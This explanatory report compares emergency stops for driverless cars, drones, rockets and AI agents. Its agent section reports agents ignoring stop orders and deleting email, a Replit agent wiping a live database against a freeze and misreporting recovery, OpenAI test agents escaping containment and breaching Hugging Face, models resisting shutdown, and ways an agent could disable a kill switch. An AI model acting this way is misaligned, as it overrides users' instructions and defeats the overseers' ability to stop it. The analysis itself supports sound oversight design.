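These stalls caused few known injuries, and they are not evidence that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers. But they show that a company can't judge a stop by considering one car alone. Other drivers can go round a single car that halts for an hour, but if 100 cars in a fleet of 1,000 halt together, they can close the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need.

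### What the rules require

California's rules now address blocked fire engines. A state law, AB 1777, whose main duties took effect in July 2026, requires robotaxi companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter next to it can speak to a remote operator. Officials can send the company an electronic message marking out an emergency area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued in 2026 give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials' calls.

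California already required driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure and to let passengers talk to a remote operator. Companies also have to give police and fire services a plan that explains how to contact the operator, switch off the automated system and move the car.

United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but can ask a person to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not emergency braking. The first version of the regulation applied only up to 60 km/h, in effect to traffic jams, and had the car stop in its lane. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed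 automatic lane changes, which give a car some chance of reaching the hard shoulder. This matters at motorway speeds because following drivers don't expect a stationary car in their lane.

European Union rules from 2022 require cars with no driver to give passengers a way to request a stop. German law requires these cars to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation that would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their driving system is safe.

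Most of these rules specify who must be able to reach the car or its operator, but they give companies much more freedom over where the car should stop, the decision that went wrong in the Cruise crash. The remote measures also depend on working networks. The San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile service as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could cause far worse disruption. California's two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, which a car that has lost its connection won't receive. Such a car needs its own rule for getting out of the way rather than simply halting in the lane.

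## What happens when an unmanned aircraft is told to stop?

A driverless car stays where it stops, even if that is a bad place. An aircraft needs lift to stay up, so cutting its power makes it fall, much as a walking robot topples when its motors go off. Even a short fall can kill someone. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, cites an oil-industry tool for judging the danger of dropped objects. By that tool's measure, a 5-kilogram object, about the weight of a small drone, could kill a person in a hard hat after falling 3 metres.

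### Ways to end a flight

| Option | What still has to work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors, battery, sensors and flight controller | Lasts only until the battery runs down, and most winged aircraft can't do it |
| Return to the take-off point | All of these, plus navigation | The aircraft flies on with its fault, over whatever lies on the way |
| Land nearby | Controlled flight and a way to find clear ground | There may be no clear ground |
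| Deploy a parachute | The parachute and its trigger | Needs enough height to open, and the wind chooses the landing place |
| Cut thrust | The cut-off device | The aircraft falls or glides without control |
| Destroy the vehicle | Explosive charges and their trigger | Debris still falls |

The gentler ways to stop a drone need more of its equipment to be working. A drone with a working battery and a confused pilot can hover, but one with a failed flight controller can't, so designers keep a drastic option as a backup.

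On rockets and large unmanned aircraft, that reserve is the flight termination system, which ends the flight by cutting thrust, forcing a descent or destroying the vehicle. It has to work after other equipment has failed, so it needs its own power, wiring and source of commands. If it relied on the rocket's guidance computer, one fault could both send the rocket towards a town and disable the means of stopping it. The termination unit that NASA helped the company Sagrad build for rockets is therefore an independent, self-contained subsystem, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. It compares sensor data with the mission's limits and ends the flight if it detects a problem the rocket can't correct.

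An unmanned aircraft needs a rule for what to do when it loses radio contact, called its lost-link behaviour. It might circle, fly home, land or cut its engine. Carrying on is the worst choice for an aircraft with plenty of fuel. In May 2020, a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft flew away during a test in Latvia with enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and the aircraft turned up in a tree 13 days later.

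### The kill switch at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda demonstrated a 95-kilogram racing drone, the Airspeeder Mk II, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Just over a minute after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command, and the remote pilot realised he had lost control. The colleague beside him tried the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody.

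The drone climbed because, when it lost its signal, it levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting, which happened to be high enough for a climb. Alauda intended this lost-link behaviour to keep the drone stable while the pilot tried to regain contact. The drone had no satellite navigation and couldn't return by itself, so the kill switch was the only safeguard left.

The kill switch had its own battery and its own radio frequency. To use it, someone typed a command into a laptop, and a bare transmitter hanging from the laptop's USB cable sent the signal. On the drone, a relay was supposed to open and cut power to the flight controller, which would stop the motors. But the kill switch and the flight controller were in the same box, so a single shock could have damaged both. Alauda had moved that box from another drone after a hard landing the day before.

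Alauda had also wired the relay to stay closed when the kill switch had no power. A flat battery or a broken wire would leave the drone flying normally, with no sign that the kill switch had failed. In a factory stop circuit, by contrast, a broken wire halts the machine. The kill switch's radio link was one-way, so the crew couldn't check during the flight whether the switch still worked. They had used it successfully before take-off, but their radio coverage test included only the flight controls.

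Investigators couldn't establish why either system failed, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder. They found that the relay and a power lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board, perhaps on impact. When they reattached the parts, the switch worked every time. Alauda blamed a radio frequency conflict for the loss of control, but the kill switch used a different frequency, so that alone would not explain why it failed too.

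The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the motors automatically as soon as the control link failed, and to wire the relay so that losing the kill switch also cut the power. Either change would occasionally have destroyed a drone because of a trivial fault, but that was clearly the better choice when flying over an empty field next to a town and an event with 35,000 visitors.

Even a working kill switch would have left little time to use it. A drone that loses power at the permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 metres per second falls for about two seconds and lands 22 metres further on. A buffer zone 45 metres wide separated the display area from the strip in front of the spectators. To keep the drone inside the buffer, someone had to send the stop command within 2.1 seconds of the drone entering it. European guidance assumes a reaction time of two seconds, but Alauda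 allowed none in its calculation, which the regulator checked. During the display the drone reached 25 metres per second, more than twice the limit. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres as it fell, crossing the whole buffer even if someone had sent the command the instant it entered.

### A command from another range

The Global Hawk is an unmanned long-range surveillance aircraft. On 29 March 1999, one was flying at 41,000 feet over a test range at China Lake, California, when it received a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. Staff at Nellis were testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month.

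The aircraft carried out the command correctly. It shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert (Time's *The Pentagon Capers*). It could not distinguish Nellis's signals from its own controllers' signals. The crash destroyed the $45 million aircraft but injured nobody, because it happened inside a restricted area (NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999)).

Flight International reported that Nellis was more than 250 kilometres away and that the ranges coordinated their radio frequencies only within their own training areas. That had been adequate for lower aircraft, but from 41,000 feet the horizon is about 400 kilometres away, so a Global Hawk can receive signals that an aircraft near the ground would not.

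The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, gave a more detailed explanation, which Norris reported that autumn. The aircraft normally received a monitoring tone, and if that tone stopped, it would fly back and land. A second tone armed the termination system, and a third kept it from activating. When the aircraft banked, it briefly lost a carrier signal that also prevented activation, just as the test signal arrived. The Air Force investigation found that no termination transmitter was operating on the Edwards range, where the flight had begun, so the lost carrier presumably came from somewhere else. NASA's simpler summary says that the aircraft received both the arm and destruct commands from an uninvolved range.

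An inadvertent destruct command also ended a flight of the Strategic Target System, a US Army missile, after about 55 seconds, while the missile was under control and on course (NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001)). These two losses prompted a programme, described in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, to encrypt termination commands. Encryption helps keep out stray and hostile signals, but a wrong key can then block a genuine stop, as it can on Poland's new railway radio.

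### One lever with two functions

A US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, a surveillance aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. Nobody had meant to stop the aircraft, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) traces the crash to a lever in the ground control station.

The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, where pushing a lever forward supplied fuel to the engine and moving it to the middle shut the engine down. A camera operator sat at the second, where the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stayed in the middle. If one console failed, the pilot could fly the aircraft from the other.

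That night the pilot's console froze, and he transferred control to the second one without consulting the checklist, which required him to match the levers first. The second console's lever was in the middle position. Before the transfer, that position was a camera setting, but after it, the same position cut off the fuel.

The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The second console's main display didn't normally show engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. With the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut down some equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and the transponder that identified it to air traffic control. The pilot then sent it into its lost-link routine, a programmed route to fly until contact returned. It began the route without engine power, sank below the reach of the ground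 station's radio and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured.

The lost-link routine could not save the aircraft because it relied on a working engine, and the aircraft could not restart its engine by itself. The NTSB believed that the pilot could have restarted it from the second console if he had recognised the problem quickly. Another defect was that, if contact never returned, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere on the route. The contractor who planned the route had not taken enough care to avoid towns. The NTSB wanted the aircraft to head for a safe place to crash instead.

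The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of the flight instructor who should have been supervising him. The console deserves more of the blame than this finding suggests. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft, operated by the Coast Guard, had stopped after a switch between operating positions, and only a successful restart had saved the aircraft. Someone dealing with a frozen screen at four in the morning is likely to skip a step eventually. After the crash, designers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions, which would make a safe transfer depend much less on the checklist.

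### Motors off at 66 metres

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones were coming in to land at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later the second did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds and ends at about 130 km/h.

A drone has to switch off its propellers after landing because spinning blades can injure anyone who approaches. Faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser light, indicated that two Amazon drones had already landed, so the software shut down their motors (Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg report). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication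 from a recent software update.

Bloomberg reported from NTSB documents that the update had made the lidar more vulnerable to rain, and described a light rain that morning. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. Whether or not it rained, a wrong height reading was enough to stop the motors.

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two sensors in addition to lidar. These were squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the drone registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. At 66 metres neither prong would have been pushed in, so the lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing.

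Amazon hasn't explained why it removed the prongs from the MK30, but the new drone no longer lands in customers' gardens; it drops parcels from about 13 feet. The company called Bloomberg's account misleading, said it had found other ways to replicate the missing sensors, and objected to the claim that the old design would have prevented the crashes. Nobody can prove that claim, but if the source described the voting correctly, the prongs would very probably have kept the motors running. Amazon has since changed the software to use several sensor inputs, so that a single wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash.

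### Two rockets

Rockets carry so much fuel that an intact one falling on a town could kill hundreds of people. Their termination systems therefore usually break the rocket apart in the air, ideally over the sea. For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided whether to trigger them. A NASA engineer told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan that this decision takes a person three to five seconds, while an automatic system on the rocket needs only milliseconds.

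SpaceX's Starship had such an automatic system on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023. When the rocket left its planned path and began to tumble, the system issued a destruct command and fired all its detonators. But Starship stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the system had taken far too long to rupture the tanks, and the thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy the rocket.

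On launch day, SpaceX told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the termination system had "activated as intended" (SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023)). The detonators had worked, but the system was meant to break up the rocket. Automation saved the few seconds a human would have needed to decide, but the weak charges delayed the breakup by about ten times as long. FAA (2023) accepted 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX fitted larger charges for the second flight that November, when the system triggered again and the upgrade seemed to work, as OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports.

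Rocket Lab lost a working rocket on the first flight of its Electron, launched from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after lift-off, at a height of 224 kilometres, the equipment that gave the safety officers the rocket's position stopped receiving usable data, so they ended the flight, as their procedure required. Rocket Lab's own receivers were still getting good data, which showed the rocket on course for orbit, SpaceNews reported. A contractor had failed to switch on error correction in a device that translated the radio signals. Peter Beck, the company's chief executive, said that fixing the problem meant ticking a box in some software.

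The officers were right to follow the procedure. Without reliable data they couldn't distinguish a healthy rocket from a wayward one, and if they had waited a few more seconds, a wayward one might have flown beyond their control. Hesitation has done far more harm elsewhere. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course immediately after launch and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system but China chose not to use it because it feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

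An automatic unit on board would have saved Electron because it wouldn't have needed the contractor's equipment, but Starship's problem occurred even though it already had such a unit.

### False stops and missed stops

An emergency stop can fail when it is needed, as at Goodwood (a missed stop), or end a flight that was going well, as with the Global Hawk and Electron (a false stop). Most design choices that reduce the risk of one increase the risk of the other. Alauda's relay protected the drone from faults in the kill switch but left the town exposed. Electron's procedure protected people on the ground from a rocket that nobody could track, but it meant losing a rocket that was working properly.

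The time limit for lost data poses the same problem as a watchdog's timeout on a factory radio link, but with more at stake. If safety officers wait ten seconds before ending a flight, an off-course rocket moving at 3 kilometres per second will travel another 30 kilometres.

A designer who adds a second channel for detecting emergencies must also decide whether either channel can stop the aircraft alone or both must agree. If each channel independently misses one real emergency in 100 and calls for a needless stop on one normal flight in 1,000, letting either channel stop the aircraft leaves only one emergency in 10,000 unanswered, but a false alarm from either one causes a needless stop. Requiring both to agree reduces needless stops to about one normal flight in a million, but a single faulty channel can then block a real stop.

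The table applies these invented rates to 100,000 flights, of which 100 involve a real emergency. It also includes the MK27's arrangement, which acts on whatever at least two of three sensors indicate.

| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 100 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.01 | 200 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2 | 0.1 |
| Three channels, any two can stop | 0.03 | 0.3 |

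With two channels, letting either one stop the aircraft prevents about two missed stops but causes about 200 extra false ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least 100 times as bad as a false one. That may well be true over a cleared test range, where a false stop wrecks one aircraft and a missed one could send it into a crowd or an airliner. Over a busy street, a false stop also drops the aircraft on people, so the case for requiring both channels to agree is much stronger. Frequent false stops also give people a reason to disable the system, as they do with factory gates.

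Three channels do better than one on both counts, so voting is attractive despite the extra weight and cost. But the figures hold only if the channels fail independently. If one false alarm in ten came from a cause common to all three, such as a bad software update, the false stops in the last row would rise from 0.3 to about 10. The MK27's two prongs were the same kind of sensor, so if mud had jammed both in the pressed position, they could have outvoted a correct lidar reading.

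The harm done by a false stop also changes during a flight. In 2026, automatic safety features halted the launch of Starship's thirteenth test flight just as its engines began to fire, and left the rocket intact on the pad (Scientific American's *Unlucky number 13?*). Whether or not the abort was necessary, SpaceX lost only a launch attempt, whereas shutting down the engines a minute later would have destroyed the rocket. It therefore makes sense to stop at the slightest doubt before lift-off and to demand better evidence afterwards.

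The balance changes again when a vehicle carries people. NASA (2023) warns that companies are adapting termination systems from uncrewed rockets for crewed ones. These systems protect the public, but they lack the safeguards needed against accidental activation during a crew's ascent to orbit, and they don't allow for the crew's emergency escape.

### What regulators require

Regulators adjust their requirements to what is below the aircraft. European rules adopted in 2019 divide drone operations into three categories. The "open" category allows low-risk flights by drones under 25 kilograms without individual permission. A drone in this category that could hit someone with more than 80 joules of energy may not deliberately fly over people not involved in the flight. By comparison, the Airspeeder hit the wheat field with about 24,800 joules. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category,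 where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The third category covers the most dangerous flights, which face rules like those for crewed aircraft.

A risk assessment can be wrong, though. Alauda's assessment listed a lost radio link as potentially catastrophic but "improbable". It relied on the kill switch and did not cover what would happen if the switch failed. The British regulator approved the flights without inspecting the drone. The AAIB recommended that the regulator examine safety-critical equipment in detail, require evidence that radio links work where the drone will fly, and set a minimum standard for safety systems such as automatic return or parachutes.

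For rockets, the US Space Force sets the requirements that protect the public from uncrewed launches, and NASA has to add its own to protect crews (NASA, *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles*, 2024). The FAA licenses commercial launches and can withhold permission for the next flight until a company has fixed its termination system, as it did with Starship.

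Delivery drones are harder to regulate this way because every day they fly over homes, where there is no safe place to fall. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other, and their batteries caught fire. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the crashes when it urged caution over the FAA's proposed rules for expanding commercial drone flights.

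A month later, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. The collision damaged its propellers, but it carried out what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". In this procedure, the drone switches to vertical flight if necessary, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands under power. Amazon tests the procedure by simulating fog, blocked landing sites and equipment failures. The landing in Waco worked because the damaged propellers could still hold the drone up.

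## How are software AI agents stopped today?

Unlike a drone's crew, anyone who wants to stop an AI agent has to choose what to stop, because the agent is spread over several programs and computers, often belonging to different companies. Stopping one can leave the others running.

### The parts of an agent

An agent that tidies up someone's email is built around a model, which receives and returns text but has no direct access to the mailbox. A second program, often called the harness, sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, for instance to search for messages older than a week. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or something interrupts the harness.

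The tools are ordinary programs, such as a mail client that accepts typed commands. They work only because the harness holds credentials, which are passwords or digital keys that the mail service accepts as proof of the owner's permission. The harness and tools run on a host computer, such as a laptop at home or a rented machine in the cloud. The model usually runs in a data centre because it is too large for a home computer.

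| Stop | What it acts on | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The text the model receives | Everything, unless the model responds by ending its requests |
| Cancelling the run | The harness's loop | Commands already running, tasks scheduled for later |
| Killing the process | The harness as a program on the host | Other programs it started |
| Revoking credentials | Access to a particular service | The agent itself, and its access to other services |
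| Blocking the network | The host's connections | Work on the host and on anything it can still reach |
| Cutting power | All the equipment on that supply | Copies running elsewhere |

A chat message is the weakest of these methods because it only adds text to the conversation. The harness may hold the message until the current step finishes, and the model may then keep working anyway. In some experiments, models have resisted shutdown. Cancelling the run is more reliable because the harness handles the cancel button itself and stops calling the model.

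If the harness has frozen or doesn't respond to the stop button, the host's operating system can kill it. The operating system can either send a signal to finish up and exit, which a program may not act on, or end the program by force. Programs that the harness started may keep running even after a forced kill. Many agents also run as background services that the operating system restarts automatically whenever they die, so a user who kills one may find it running again a few seconds later.

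Revoking an agent's credentials works even if nobody knows where the agent is running. But many services issue temporary keys that last about an hour, and some check only whether a key is genuine and unexpired, not whether the owner has cancelled it. The agent could then keep working until the key expires. It may also hold other keys that the owner has forgotten.

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends keeping the switch outside both the harness and the model's reasoning, so that the agent can't override or disable it. This is sound advice, but running the switch as a separate program on the same computer may not be enough, because an agent with administrator rights there could turn it off.

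None of these stops undoes what the agent has already done. Stopping the agent does not recall an email it has sent, and a deleted file can be restored only if someone kept a copy.

### Who holds which switch

The user of the email agent can kill the harness, but only the mail service can invalidate its key, and only the company running the model can stop it from answering. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), sorts these ways of stopping an agent into "intervention levels", which range from the hardware up to the software that lets an agent act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner.

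Stops at every level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops cause more collateral damage. If the company running the email agent's model shut the model down entirely, the inbox would be safe, but every other customer would lose the model too.

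The right stop also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's account or IP address. An agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and the owners of those stops would have to coordinate. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore needs to know where the incident originates, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to reach them, and someone has to verify afterwards that the stop worked.

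In an emergency, finding the answers could easily take longer than the shutdown itself. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND Corporation, says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He considers a worldwide cutoff almost impossible.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. This would act as a dead-man switch, so nobody would have to find the right machine quickly. But the service that sends the messages would have to be extremely reliable. If it worked 99.99 per cent of the time, it would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and any interruption longer than a minute would halt every chip that relied on it, including those serving hospitals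 and banks. Letting chips run longer without a message would prevent some of these shutdowns, but it would also give a rogue agent more time to run.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026) includes Yue's account of what happened and a screenshot of the conversation.

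Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded what the model could take in at once. This triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait, so the model no longer had it.

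The agent began clearing out the inbox. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6.01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6.02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6.03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

The screenshot doesn't show why the stop messages failed. The harness may have held them back, or the model may have received them and continued. A third possibility is that a command was already deleting in a loop. One of the agent's commands carries the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a command like that can keep running without further requests from the model. A stop message may then come too late even if the model obeys it.

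Yue's instruction to wait and her orders to stop had the same weakness, because both were only text in the conversation. If the harness had required her to click before every deletion, compaction couldn't have removed the rule. Read-only access to her mail would have been better still, since the agent needed nothing more to make suggestions. The damage may have been limited, since at least one of the commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

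### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and run programs in a web browser. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

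A stop button would not have helped Lemkin, because a single command did the damage and he found out afterwards. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. An agent's account of what it has done is also model output, so anyone deciding what to do after a stop should check it against the system's own records.

Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. Both measures limit what the agent can reach, which was the right response because the deletion happened too fast for anyone to interrupt.

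### Agents that left OpenAI's tests

The longest-running case in the public record happened at OpenAI, which controlled the model, the harness and much of the hardware. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in internal training and testing got onto the internet on 26 May 2026, although their environments were meant to prevent it. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not learn how significant they were.

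On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and let the tests resume.

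By 8 July the agents had outside access again, and over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained access and 54 days after they first got out. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

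OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and blocking access to them prevents anyone from starting new copies.

Almost all of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the runs. Even if OpenAI had needed an hour to shut them down, that would have been less than half a per cent of the 11 days, so a faster kill switch would have made little difference. A different decision on 27 June might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

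OpenAI has since described a stricter procedure. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Read literally, this rule would have required staff to pause the test on 27 June, because the alert was genuine. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when the people on call may not understand what they are seeing.

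Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before the deadline, and many agents may be running at once. OpenAI told two members of Congress in September 2026 that it was building automated shutdown, with the eventual aim of stopping severe cases without waiting for a person. That will remove the half-hour delay, but it will also needlessly interrupt some expensive experiments, which will give the company's engineers a reason to make the trigger less sensitive.

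### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Long before AI agents, fast trading software showed that people can badly misjudge a stop when they don't know what has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order-routing software of Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the events in an order of October 2013.

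In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight routing servers, and a technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once they had filled it. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when the order was filled.

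When the market opened, flagged orders that reached the eighth server set off Power Peg, which sent out smaller orders endlessly. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. With the new code gone, flagged orders activated the old Power Peg code that was still on those servers, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

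Reverting to the previous version is normally a sound response to a bad update, and the staff had no time to investigate. Halting the router would have been safer because they could have done it without knowing the cause. But it would have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

Before the market opened, a Knight system sent employees 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding it didn't block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. An automatic cutoff linked to the limit could have stopped the orders before anyone at Knight noticed the problem.

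### The red button in the data centre

Many American data centres have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, which comes close to the popular idea of a kill switch. It disconnects all the computers in a room and usually the air conditioning. It is meant to protect people from fire and electric shock, for instance when firefighters need to spray water on the equipment. The US National Electrical Code allows less restrictive wiring in computer rooms that have such a disconnect, and recent editions waive the disconnect for some critical facilities under strict conditions.

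A data centre's emergency power-off button traditionally sits beside the exit, where people can mistake it for the door release. In January 2005 someone in a Seattle data centre pressed one by accident and cut power to LiveJournal, a blogging service with millions of accounts. Restoring the service took much longer than restoring the power, because LiveJournal's staff had to check and repair databases that had lost power while in use.

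Nobody has a reliable rate for such accidents. In surveys by the Ponemon Institute in 2010 and 2013, about half of the respondents who had suffered outages named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause. That category also includes all other human error, and the sponsor sold backup power equipment. Still, operators worry enough about accidental presses to put covers, alarms and warning signs on the buttons, and some have removed the buttons where the rules allow.

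Restoring power can do more damage than cutting it. In May 2017 a power failure at a British Airways data centre stranded about 75,000 passengers. The chief executive of the airline's parent company said that an engineer had disconnected the supply and then restored it in an uncontrolled way, which physically damaged the servers.

An EPO button would stop an agent running in the room, along with everyone else's work there. But cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a room by restarting the work elsewhere, so an agent built the same way could be running again in another building within minutes.

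### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants and those that help run critical infrastructure. Ordinary email and coding agents usually fall outside this category.

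Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

In August 2026, the Commission did gain a different power, under Article 93, to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies most agents, as Constantin reports. This power is closer to a product recall than to an emergency stop, because it can be used to take a dangerous model off the European market but isn't designed to halt an agent that is in the middle of deleting files.

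### California's proposals

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight. The order asked experts to consider a mandatory shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers from universities and the technology industry.

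Under the recommendations published on 18 November, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). That condition keeps the state from overruling engineers who are already dealing with the problem. But the power would not have helped in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI didn't refuse to stop its agents; it didn't realise for weeks how serious the problem was.

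These are proposals for legislation, so the state does not yet have the power. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The federal bills

The most detailed federal proposal on shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Republican support. By mid-September it was still in committee, according to Hall.

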